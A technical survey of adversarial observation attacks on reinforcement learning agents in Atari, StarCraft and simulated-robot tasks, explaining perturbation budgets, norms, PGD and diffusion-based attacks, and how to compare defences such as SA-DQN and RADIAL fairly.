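# Comparing adversarial defences in reinforcement learning fairly: perturbation budgets and cooperative tasks

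## Attacks on observations and how defences are compared

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each step, it observes its situation, acts, and receives a number as its reward. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker can make a trained agent play badly by slightly altering the images it receives from a video game. In many of the tests, changing each pixel by at most a thousandth of its range cut the agent's score by half or more. Researchers have since proposed many training methods, known as adversarial defences, that aim to keep an agent's score high under such attacks. Whether one defence beats another depends on how large a change the attacker may make, how strong the attacker is, how carefully each method was tuned, and whether the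 task has one agent or a team.

### States, policies and returns

The usual model of a task is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a) and gives the agent a reward R(s, a, s′). An observation is what the agent sees of the state. In the simplest tasks the observation equals the state, and an observation attack makes the observation differ from the state.

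A policy π is the agent's rule for acting, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a when it sees state s. The return is the total reward over an episode. In theory and in training, researchers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes the return r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. The value V(s) is the agent's expected return from state s onwards, and the action value Q(s, a) is its expected return if it takes action a in s and then follows its policy.

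The deep Q-network (DQN), one of two learning algorithms that recur in this field, estimates Q. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the network takes raw pixels as input and estimates future reward, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. A periodically updated copy of the network supplies that next value, which holds the target network fixed between updates, and the training examples are drawn at random from a memory of past steps. The 2015 version took four consecutive frames as input and, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), exceeded human-level performance on 29 of 49 Atari games.

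Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy itself. It collects episodes with the current policy, then makes actions that did better than expected more likely and the others less likely. The method in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) clips the ratio between an action's new and old probability, which removes the incentive to move the policy far in one update. (That paper writes the width of the clip as ε too. It has nothing to do with an attacker's budget.)

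### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalised observation attacks as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. In state s, the attacker picks a false state ν(s) and the agent draws its action from π(·|ν(s)), but the environment moves on from the true state s. In their example, a car plans its route from a GPS reading. A wrong reading does not change the car's position, but it can make the car steer into a wall. Observation attacks differ from attacks that change the physics of the task, such as a robot's mass, and from games in which an opponent's moves alter the true state.

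An attacker with no limits would make the problem trivial, so for each true state s, the model limits the attacker to a set B(s) of false states. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, B(s) is a ball containing every state within a distance ε of s, and ε is the perturbation budget. B(s) is the central part of the threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, how often and with what knowledge. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker's choice depends only on the current state and follows the same rule throughout.

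For a fixed policy, the value under the strongest such attacker satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with a drawn from π(·|ŝ) and s′ from p(·|s, a).

The false state ŝ affects only the policy, while the reward and the next state depend on the true s. Zhang and colleagues proved that applying the right-hand side repeatedly converges to this worst-case value. This is practical for a task with a handful of states, but not for a neural network with a large continuous input, because nobody can compute the minimum exactly at every state.

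Attacks can also reverse the ranking of two policies. Zhang and colleagues built a task with three states in which the attacker swaps the first two and presents the third as the first. The policy that is best without an attack then gets no reward, because the attacker can make its every action wrong, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected and still collects some reward. They also proved that under the strongest attacker, a policy that is best from every state need not exist, because protecting one state can reduce the value of another. So even against the strongest attacker, which of two defences is better may depend on where the episodes start.

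Three measurements follow from the model. Clean return is what the agent collects when nobody attacks it. Attacked return is what it collects under a given attack at a given budget. Worst-case return is the lowest return that any permitted attacker could cause, and experimenters estimate it with the lowest attacked return they find. Apart from sampling noise, any error in this estimate makes the defence look better than it is, because a better attacker might have lowered the return further.

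### Measuring the size of a change

The shape of the ball depends on the norm used to measure the change. Suppose an attacker changes the observation (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) to (0.53, 0.16, 0.80), a change of (0.03, −0.04, 0). The l_∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single entry, 0.04. The l_2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. With a budget of ε = 0.04, this change is therefore allowed under the l_∞ norm but not under the l_2 norm.

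With three entries and a budget of 0.04, the l_∞ ball is a cube around the observation and the l_2 ball is a sphere that just fits inside it. At a corner of the cube, every entry has moved by 0.04, so the Euclidean distance from the original observation is 0.04 × √3, about 0.069. This distance grows with the square root of the number of entries. Huang and colleagues fed their agents four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, which puts a corner of the l_∞ ball at a distance of 168ε, so they gave their l_2 attacker a radius of 168ε rather than ε. They also tried the l_1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, and scaled its budget in the same way. At the same nominal ε, the l_1 attacker did the most damage of the three, by changing a few pixels a great deal. A budget is hard to interpret unless both its norm and the scale of the numbers it applies to are given (1/255 is one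 brightness step in an ordinary image).

### Searching the ball with gradients

An attacker with access to the network can find a harmful point in the ball by computing how a loss changes with each entry of the observation, just as training computes how a loss changes with each of the network's weights. The attacker's loss should be high when the agent acts badly. Huang and colleagues treated the agent's preferred action as the correct one and used a loss that rises as the network assigns that action a lower probability. Because DQN has no action probabilities, they first converted its Q-values into probabilities.

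Their attack took one step, adding ε to every entry where an increase would raise the loss and subtracting ε everywhere else. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for it in image classification, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark attack. Under an l_∞ budget, PGD runs as follows.

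1. Start at a random point inside the ball around the true observation.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each entry of the current point.
3. Move every entry by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back into the ball: an entry that has strayed more than ε from its original value returns to the edge.
5. Repeat from the gradient computation a set number of times, then give the agent the final point as its observation.

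The same three numbers can serve as an example, with ε = 0.04, α = 0.03 and, for simplicity, a start at the true observation. If the gradient at the start has signs (+, −, +), the first step leads to (0.53, 0.17, 0.83). If the gradient there has signs (+, −, −), the second step leads to (0.56, 0.14, 0.80), which projection changes to (0.54, 0.16, 0.80). The one-step attack would have stopped at (0.54, 0.16, 0.84), because it uses only the gradient at the start and the effect of the third entry reverses after that.

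PGD is effective against undefended agents. Zhang and colleagues trained a DQN agent that won every game of Pong with the maximum score of 21. Ten steps of PGD at an l_∞ budget of 1/255 lowered its score to −21, the minimum.

It is harder to say how close PGD comes to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that isolated points with a far higher loss might exist. Reinforcement learning adds a further gap, because this form of PGD is optimised to cause a bad action at the current step, while the attacker wants a low return over the whole episode. A learned attacker, trained by reinforcement learning against one particular agent, can be optimised to lower the return directly.

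### Teams that share a reward

In a cooperative task, several agents act at once. Each sees only its own local observation and chooses its own action, but all receive the same reward, which depends on the true state and all the agents' actions. An attacker can therefore choose which agents to deceive. For example, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested a budget of 0.1 on all agents and 0.2 on a single agent.

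Most current methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. Training takes place in a simulator or laboratory, where the learning algorithm can access every agent's observations and the full state. After training, each agent chooses its actions using only its own observations.

*QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) extends Q-learning to teams. Each agent's network estimates the value of its own actions from local observations, and a mixing network combines these estimates into one team value during training. The mixing weights are never negative, so a rise in one agent's value never lowers the team's, and the team gets its best joint action when every agent picks its own best action. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, however, that the team values in some tasks do not break up this way.

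MAPPO is PPO with a value function that takes global information as input. The value function is used only during training, so each agent's policy still runs on local observations. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) studies MAPPO on four sets of tasks.

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual test, SMAC, which is built on the strategy game StarCraft II. It has 14 battle scenarios. Each learning agent controls one unit, and the game's scripted AI commands the enemy. An agent observes the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of every unit within its sight range, along with the last actions of visible allies and some terrain, all divided by their maximum values. It cannot tell a dead teammate from one out of sight. Success is measured by win rate, so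 damage from an attack on observations shows up as lost battles.

### Reading a results table

Papers on defences usually report results in a table with one row per defence, one column per attack and a single budget per task. The table below shows results from Zhang and colleagues for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The budget is ε = 0.075 in the l_∞ norm on normalised states, and each entry is the mean return over 50 episodes.

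| Training method | Clean | Random | Critic | MAD | RS | RS+MAD | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defence | 3168 | 2915 | 1799 | 1505 | 779 | 734 | 734 |
| PPO, attacked in half of its training steps | 174 | 141 | 69 | 42 | 49 | 44 | 42 |
| SA-PPO (convex version) | 3704 | 3709 | 3698 | 3443 | 1236 | 1224 | 1224 |

SA-PPO adds a penalty to PPO's training for changing the action when the observation moves within the perturbation ball. The random attack adds noise to the observation, and the critic attack uses a value estimate from the agent's own training. The MAD attack searches for the observation that changes the action most. The RS attack trains a new estimate of Q for the finished policy and follows its gradient.

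How robust an agent appears depends heavily on the attacker. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, undefended PPO lost 8% of its return to random noise and 77% to the strongest attack, so random noise alone would have made it look nearly robust. SA-PPO lost at most 7% to the first three attacks and about two thirds to the last. Six years later, in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested the same kind of penalty on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, using 2,328 attackers with different settings. Their lowest attacked return was 401, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found 2076 with the convex version of the penalty on the same task at the same budget of 0.05. The two groups trained separate agents and averaged episodes differently, so the attackers may not explain the whole gap, but the older number is hard to trust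 as an estimate of the worst case.

Each entry was also measured at only one budget. At ε = 0 there is no attack, and at a budget large enough to hide the true state no defence can help much. Between these extremes the ranking of the rows may change, and only a robustness curve, which plots return under attack against ε, would show where. Budgets also do not carry over between tasks. In another set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a budget of 0.2 on one simulated robot and 1.5 on another.

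The table does not cover tuning. Zhang and colleagues kept the settings that earlier work had found best for plain PPO and searched six values for the regularisation weight, which sets how much the penalty counts against ordinary reward. Andam and colleagues ran a wider search for each method and chose among the resulting agents partly by their returns under attack. In the 82,620 cooperative experiments of Li and colleagues, training settings mattered more than the choice of learning algorithm in 9 of 18 tasks. Those experiments tested ordinary algorithms rather than defences, but the same problem probably affects defences too. Yu and colleagues addressed this problem by giving the QMIX and MADDPG baselines they rebuilt a search of the same size as their own method's.

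Finally, some tasks barely test observation attacks. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained SMAC agents that received only their own identity and the time step. On several maps, including one with three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side, these blind agents did as well with MAPPO as agents with normal observations. On all but four maps, blind training produced a good policy with MAPPO or QMIX. Observation attacks cannot affect a blind policy at any budget, so a defence could achieve a perfect win rate under attack on such a map by training agents to ignore their observations. That defence would be useless on tasks where observations matter. The replacement benchmark, also called SMACv2, randomises the teams and starting positions in each episode, and blind agents fail on it.

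## What a budget of 1/255 allows in an image

An 8-bit image stores the brightness of each pixel as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Atari agents usually receive these numbers divided by 255, so one step of brightness becomes 1/255, or about 0.0039. Under an l_∞ budget of 1/255, the attacker can make every pixel up to one grey level lighter or darker. On the original scale from 0 to 255, the same budget is 1.

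The usual stack of four Atari frames has 28,224 entries. Changing every entry by 1/255 produces a perturbation with an l_2 norm of 168/255, or about 0.66. At 5/255, the norm is about 3.3. For an agent that receives only one frame (7,056 entries), the two norms are about 0.33 and 1.6.

An l_2 attacker limited to the same l_2 length, 0.66, can produce a very different image by changing just one of the 28,224 entries by 168 grey levels. An l_1 attacker whose budget is scaled in the same way has a total of 28,224/255, about 111, which is enough to turn 110 black pixels white. In Pong, the l_1 attack of Huang and colleagues drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball and lost the point. An l_∞ attacker at 1/255 cannot draw a ball, because it can change each pixel by at most one grey level.

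### Rounding, preprocessing and stacked frames

Some attackers can only use whole grey levels, for instance because the altered image has to be saved as an 8-bit file. With a budget below 1/255, such an attacker cannot change the image. At 1/255, it can lower each pixel by one level, leave it unchanged, or raise it by one level (fully black or fully white pixels have only two of these options). This allows up to 3^28,224 different inputs, a number with more than 13,000 digits.

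In the first attacks, Huang and colleagues often halved an agent's score with a budget of 0.001, which is about a quarter of a grey level. They note that the altered inputs become identical to the originals in 8-bit form, so the attack works only if the attacker can change the numbers after the software has scaled them and before they enter the network. The result is good evidence that the agents are fragile, but the threat model is strange, since someone with that much access could probably do damage in simpler ways. At 1/255 the one-step attack survives rounding, because it moves each entry by a full grey level. PGD can stop between levels, so its result may depend on whether the experimenters rounded the final image.

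A budget of 1/255 is tighter on the Atari screen than on the network's input, because the agent's software first turns the screen grey and shrinks it. The screen has 210 by 160 pixels in three colours, or 100,800 numbers. Each grey value is a weighted average of the three colours, and shrinking usually averages neighbouring pixels. If an attacker changes every number on the screen by at most one level, no pixel of the shrunken image changes by more than one level, and changes in opposite directions partly cancel. Zhang and colleagues added their perturbations to the scaled pixel values, which gives the attacker more freedom.

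With stacking, each frame stays in the input for four consecutive steps, so an attacker who computes a new perturbation at every step can alter the same frame in four different ways. Tekgul and Marchal (2021) objected in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* that by the later steps the agent may already have stored the clean frame in its memory. They argued that an attacker who can rewrite that memory does not need small perturbations.

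They instead used universal perturbations, which are patterns that the attacker computes in advance and adds to whatever the agent observes. To build one, the attacker records one episode, keeps the states in which the choice of action matters most, and goes through them repeatedly. Whenever the pattern fails to change the agent's action in a state, the attacker adds the smallest change that does, then trims the result to the budget. One version uses a different pattern for each position in the stack of four frames, and another uses the same pattern for all four positions. The single pattern suits an attacker who can alter each frame only once, because a frame changes position at every step.

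Tekgul and Marchal report that universal perturbations, which are not tailored to each frame, cut the returns of three kinds of agent in Breakout, Freeway and Pong by up to 100% at an l_∞ budget of 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels. Applying one took about 0.027 milliseconds, against 1.8 for earlier attacks.

### Atari scores at one grey level

The best-known results at 1/255 come from Zhang and colleagues, who trained agents on four Atari games. Their defence for DQN, SA-DQN, adds a penalty to training when a permitted change to the image could alter the agent's preferred action. One version searches for such changes with PGD, and the other computes guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs. The table gives the mean return on clean images, then under PGD. The undefended agent's RoadRunner scores come from a later test by Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement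 Learning through Adversarial Loss*.

| Training method | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no defence | 21 / −21 | 34.0 / 0 | 1308 / 56 | 43,390 / 0 |
| DQN, attacked in half of its training frames | 10.1 / −21 | 25.4 / 0 | 1126 / 9 | 22,944 / 14 |
| Robust imitation learning | 19.7 / 18.1 | 32.9 / 32.5 | 239 / 191 | 12,107 / 5,753 |
| SA-DQN (PGD) | 21 / 21 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 1245 / 1006 | 34,032 / 20,402 |
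| SA-DQN (bounds) | 21 / 21 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1235 / 1232 | 44,638 / 44,732 |

An attack with a budget of one grey level ruined the undefended agent's performance in every game. Training on attacked frames did not help, and it also lowered clean return. SA-DQN with bounds lost almost nothing under attack, although it lowered clean return in Freeway by four points. The imitation-learning row is not quite comparable with the others because its scores come from another group, which used four steps of PGD instead of ten.

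Zhang and colleagues also ran 50 steps of PGD against the bounds version, which lowered its scores no further. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because more steps of the same attack may miss the same points. The bounds themselves are a better check, since they show that at some steps of the game no attacker within the budget could have changed the action. This held for every step in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% of steps in BankHeist, and only 47.5% in RoadRunner. The RoadRunner score of 44,732 is therefore only a result against PGD.

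### Larger budgets and changed rankings

In 2021, Oikarinen and colleagues published RADIAL, a defence that penalises overlap between the guaranteed value ranges of good and bad actions. They used it at a budget of 1/255 to train agents on the same four games with DQN and with A3C, which, like PPO, adjusts the policy directly. They then tested the agents at three budgets. The table shows mean returns over 20 episodes under ten steps of PGD. It omits undefended DQN, which had collapsed in all four games by 1/255. Undefended A3C never learned Freeway.

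| Game | Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −19.8 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| | A3C, no defence | 21 | 21 | 21 | −17.9 |
| | RADIAL-A3C | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1238 | 1237 | 1213 | 1130 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 1350 | 1350 | 1348 | 1183 |
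| | A3C, no defence | 1109 | 1103 | 535 | 115 |
| | RADIAL-A3C | 1037 | 975 | 949 | 712 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |
| | A3C, no defence | 34,420 | 31,040 | 3,025 | 350 |
| | RADIAL-A3C | 34,825 | 31,960 | 29,920 | 31,545 |

Rankings at 1/255 often do not hold at larger budgets. On RoadRunner, SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN score about the same at 1/255, and both are well ahead of RADIAL-A3C. At 3/255, SA-DQN loses more than half its return and falls below RADIAL-A3C, which scores highest at 5/255. On BankHeist, an undefended A3C agent beats its defended counterpart at 1/255 but scores about a sixth as much at 5/255. In Pong, all four agents in the table get perfect scores up to 3/255, so a comparison that stopped there would show no advantage for SA-DQN over an undefended A3C agent.

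A change of one grey level ruins the scores of the undefended DQN agents but not those of the undefended A3C agents, so the DQN results alone would exaggerate how fragile undefended agents are. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that A3C held up because its slightly different network had layers that smooth out small changes, and because its training involves more randomness. Huang and colleagues found in 2017 that DQN agents were easier to attack than agents trained with A3C or TRPO, a forerunner of PPO. A defence built on one algorithm can therefore look better than a defence built on another for reasons unrelated to either defence.

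PGD also makes some of these agents look more robust than they are. Oikarinen and colleagues proposed a second measure, greedy worst-case reward. At each step, they use guaranteed bounds to list every action that an attacker might be able to cause, and they make the agent take the one it values least. At 1/255 on RoadRunner, SA-DQN scores 44,300 under PGD and 0 on this measure. Undefended A3C drops from 21 to −21 in Pong. The bounds can be loose, so the list may include actions that no real attacker could cause, and the measure may favour RADIAL because its training tightens bounds of this kind. Still, the gap between 44,300 and 0 is too wide to give a useful estimate of SA-DQN's worst-case return. Some returns under PGD also rise as the budget grows, as RADIAL-A3C's does on RoadRunner between 3/255 and 5/255, which suggests that PGD is a weak attack here. Oikarinen and colleagues explain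 that PGD only tries to change the agent's action, and a changed action is sometimes a better one.

RADIAL was also tested with PPO on ProcGen, a set of games with automatically generated levels. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played 1,000 episodes on levels drawn from the full range.

| Game | Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot | PPO, no defence | 26.1 | 22.5 | 13.5 | 8.5 |
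| | RADIAL-PPO | 26.1 | 26.1 | 25.9 | 25.8 |
| CoinRun | PPO, no defence | 6.7 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Jumper | PPO, no defence | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

RADIAL-PPO's return barely changes at budgets up to 5/255, and on new levels its clean return is about the same as undefended PPO's. On the levels used for training, its clean return is lower. In Jumper it is 6.6 against 8.7 for undefended PPO, and the two agents draw level only once the budget reaches 1/255. The only other agent is undefended, so these results don't show how RADIAL compares with other defences.

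The same pattern appears outside reinforcement learning, in behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations without any reward. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked five such methods on simulated robot-arm tasks with 84 by 84 images, using one universal perturbation per policy. On Lift, where the arm picks up a cube, they repeatedly doubled the budget, up to 32/256, and most of the methods lost much of their success rate even at small budgets. Implicit behaviour cloning had the lowest success rate without an attack (76%) but the highest at 16/256 (69%). At that budget, the success rate of a diffusion policy fell from 100% to 47%, and that of plain behaviour cloning from 97% to 7%. The order at 16/256 is uncertain because the diffusion policy's success rate had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points across three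 seeds.

A small loss under attack means little without the clean score. Implicit behaviour cloning lost almost nothing on the two harder tasks because it succeeded in at most 2% of attempts even without an attack. Random noise at 16/256 left both plain behaviour cloning and the diffusion policy at 100% success on Lift, so the damage came from the direction of the change rather than its size.

### An attack that changes what the image shows

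The Atari scores of 2020 and 2021 are now dated, and later attacks have targeted the same kinds of agent. Tekgul and Marchal found that a leading regularisation defence lost effectiveness at budgets of 0.05 (about 13 grey levels) and above, and that universal perturbations destroyed its performance in Pong. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (November 2025) dropped the budget altogether. They argue that l_p attacks leave the important part of an image, its content, unchanged, because even a large budget only adds noise. In their driving example, PGD at 15/255 makes the image visibly noisy but leaves the pedestrians on the crossing, while their own attack, SHIFT, removes the pedestrians.

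A rough calculation shows why an l_∞ ball excludes such changes. Suppose an attacker adds a car to one frame of Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, and the car covers 20 pixels that differ from the road by 0.3. The l_2 length of the change is modest: 0.3 × √20, or about 1.3, the same as moving every pixel of the frame by four grey levels. Its l_∞ size is 0.3, or about 77 grey levels, which is far outside any budget in the tables above.

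SHIFT produces these images with a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Before the attack, the attacker trains the model on ordinary play to predict the next frame from the last four frames and actions. The attacker also trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, with larger errors when an image differs from its training data. During the game, the attack generates a false frame as follows.

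1. Start from random noise and choose a history for the model to continue.
2. Remove some of the noise, so that the image moves towards a plausible next frame.
3. Shift the image in the direction that leads the agent to an action with a low Q-value in the true state.
4. Shift it again to reduce the autoencoder's error, which keeps it looking like a real frame.
5. Repeat until the noise is gone (five rounds in the experiments), then give the agent the result.

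The attack has two versions, which generate false frames from different histories. SHIFT-O continues the true history, so the false frame stays close to the real one apart from, say, a missing pedestrian. SHIFT-I continues the frames the agent has already received, creating an imaginary game that can drift far from the real one. The attacker must know the true state, the agent's policy and any defence, but needs only one diffusion model per game, whichever agent it attacks.

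Sun and colleagues attacked SA-DQN and two successors, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN, which are DQN agents trained against small l_p changes. They also attacked DP-DQN and DMBP, which use their own diffusion models to recover the true state. The table gives mean returns over 10 runs with an attack at every step, first for SHIFT-O and then for SHIFT-I. Without an attack, undefended DQN scored 21 in Pong, 34.1 in Freeway, 680 in BankHeist and 13,500 in RoadRunner.

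| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no defence | −21 / −21 | 1.2 / 12.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| SA-DQN | −21 / −20.8 | 19.4 / 19.4 | 3 / 0 | 480 / 0 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21 / −21 | 20.2 / 20.2 | 6 / 0 | 120 / 0 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 / −21 | 10.2 / 15.0 | 12 / 0 | 1,100 / 260 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 / −21 | 21.8 / 10.6 | 15 / 0 | 220 / 0 |
| DMBP | −14.0 / −20.6 | 22.0 / 19.2 | 20 / 0 | 240 / 0 |

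In three of the four games, l_p training loses almost all of its protective effect. Freeway is a partial exception. Against SHIFT-O, SA-DQN scores 19.4 points there, while undefended DQN scores 1.2, so training inside the l_p ball helps somewhat outside it. The ranking of the defences also depends on the game, as CAR-DQN does worse than SA-DQN in Freeway but better in RoadRunner.

These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the agents receive single frames instead of a stack, and undefended DQN's clean return on RoadRunner is less than a third of the 43,390 that Oikarinen and colleagues measured. The tables that compare the defences give clean returns only for the undefended agent, so a reader cannot tell how much of its clean return each defended agent lost. Even so, a fall to a few hundred points or to zero is almost certainly a large loss.

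The claim that ordinary l_p attacks are ineffective needs qualifying. It rests mainly on a Freeway test in which DP-DQN scored 30.0 under PGD at 1/255 and 29.0 at 15/255, compared with 21.8 under SHIFT-O and 10.6 under SHIFT-I. But DP-DQN is built to remove noise, which is what PGD adds. SA-DQN, which uses l_p training instead, loses over 90% of its return on RoadRunner at 5/255, so attackers could already do great harm to agents with l_p training without changing what the image shows.

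Sun and colleagues also describe a three-way trade-off. An attacker wants the false frames to change the meaning of the scene, follow plausibly from what the agent has already observed, and stay close to the true frames. According to them, every current attack achieves at most two of these. Small l_p attacks follow from the history and stay close to the true frames but don't change the meaning. SHIFT-O changes the meaning and stays close to the true frames, but it breaks continuity, as when a pedestrian vanishes between two frames. SHIFT-I changes the meaning and follows from the history, but seeing the true state even once would expose the attack.

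The trade-off is a pattern in existing attacks, not a theorem, and Sun and colleagues leave open whether a better attack could satisfy all three conditions. They formally define closeness to the truth by summing the l_2 distances between true and false frames over the last few steps and requiring the total to stay below a threshold. A defender who wants to specify how much SHIFT-O may change therefore still has to choose a budget.

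### Why a one-level budget is still useful

An attack that removes a pedestrian from the image would fool a human driver too. If the false frames are consistent with each other, a driver with no other information could only guess that they should brake. A low score against SHIFT-I may therefore reflect the agent's reliance on a single camera more than a flaw in its policy. The remedy might be a second sensor or some check on the images, which better training alone cannot provide.

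If a perturbation of 1/255 makes an agent fail, the fault lies with the agent. In Pong, a change this small does not move the ball or the paddles, and a human player would not notice it. If it makes an undefended agent go from winning every point to losing every point, the agent's actions must depend on differences that are irrelevant to the game. A budget of one intensity level isolates that failure. An agent that fails at 1/255 is also not robust to image perturbations under any broader threat model that includes such changes.

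The same argument supports testing well beyond 1/255. At 5/255 the objects on the screen are still in place and a person could keep playing, yet SA-DQN's score on RoadRunner falls from 44,300 to 3,350. Some changes that a person would easily ignore also fall outside the l_∞ ball. Slightly rotating or shifting the picture moves edges, which can change individual pixels by far more than a few grey levels. Sun and colleagues cite work by Ezgi Korkmaz in which small changes of this kind, as well as changes in brightness and blur, defeated agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' method.

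## Choosing a budget when the state is a list of physical quantities

The state of a simulated robot is a list of quantities with different units, whereas every entry in an image is a grey level. Hopper's state has 11 entries: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the thigh, leg and foot joints, the forward and vertical velocities, and the angular velocities of the torso and the three joints. With an l_∞ budget of 0.05 on the raw numbers, an attacker could misreport the height by 5 centimetres, an angle by 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) and a velocity by 5 centimetres per second. There is no reason to expect these errors to do equal harm. Five centimetres may be a large part of a hop, while 0.05 radians per second hardly matters for a joint that swings at several radians per second.

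### What normalising does to the units

Experimenters usually deal with this by normalising the state. They record each entry over many steps, subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation. The result has no physical unit, and ε is then a number of standard deviations. Suppose a robot's height has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and one of its joint velocities has a standard deviation of 2 radians per second. A budget of 0.075 then allows an error of 7.5 millimetres in the height and 0.15 radians per second in the velocity.

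Zhang and colleagues measured their budgets on normalised states, so the units are standard deviations. If two states differ by no more than 2ε in any entry, an attacker with budget ε can make them look identical by reporting their midpoint for both. On Hopper, the budget was 0.075, so this works on states up to 0.15 standard deviations apart in each entry. On Reacher, a simulated arm that moves towards a target, the budget was 1.5, so the states can be three standard deviations apart. If an entry follows a bell curve, about 87% of its values lie within 1.5 standard deviations of the mean, and the attacker could replace all of those with the mean, which is close to switching the sensor off.

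Normalised budgets also depend on which agent's movements are used to calculate the standard deviations. For agents trained with DDPG, a relative of DQN for continuous actions, Zhang and colleagues used the undefended agent's, so the scale is the same for every defence. PPO programs commonly keep separate running statistics for each agent. If one agent's speed varies more, its standard deviation for velocity is larger, and the same ε lets the attacker misreport its velocity by more metres per second. Two defences tested at ε = 0.075 may therefore face attacks of different physical sizes.

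### Where the customary budgets come from

The budgets of 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d come from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 experiments, although an appendix table from 2020 lists some of the same Hopper returns under a budget of 0.05, probably by mistake. The usual 0.15 for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, comes from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by much the same group. That paper kept the two older values and described its budgets as set similarly to those of 2020. It also used 0.15 for Ant, a four-legged robot that had a budget of 0.2 in the earlier DDPG experiments.

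Zhang and colleagues gave bounded sensor error as an example of what might determine the set of permitted false states. According to *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (Chen, Liu and Katz, 2026), in practice researchers often choose the budget empirically, and the number does not directly indicate how much performance is lost.

The usual budgets are not equally severe either. Against the strongest attacks of 2021, undefended PPO kept 20% of its clean return on Hopper (636 of 3167) and 24% on Walker2d (1086 of 4472). On HalfCheetah its return fell from 7117 to −660, and on Ant from 5687 to −872, because the attacker made the robots move in the wrong direction. Averaging a defence's results over the four tasks would therefore combine tests of quite different severity.

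### Noise on one entry at a time

Chen and colleagues tested how much each entry matters to one PPO agent trained on Hopper. At every step, they added a constant to a single entry of the agent's state and left the other ten correct. The agent's mean return was 3547.9 with nothing added. The table gives its mean return over 20 episodes for each constant.

| Entry with noise | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
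|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torso height | 3282.5 | 2169.2 | 1501.0 | 1093.8 |
| Torso angle | 3580.5 | 3575.7 | 3468.9 | 3583.8 |
| Thigh joint angle | 3486.3 | 3440.7 | 2918.6 | 2172.6 |
| Leg joint angle | 3497.9 | 3540.5 | 3153.6 | 3098.3 |
| Foot joint angle | 3499.9 | 3294.4 | 2632.2 | 2539.1 |
| Forward velocity | 3490.9 | 3245.6 | 3217.5 | 2399.4 |
| Vertical velocity | 3435.4 | 3035.1 | 1967.7 | 994.7 |
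| Torso angular velocity | 3475.6 | 3395.5 | 1627.0 | 414.6 |
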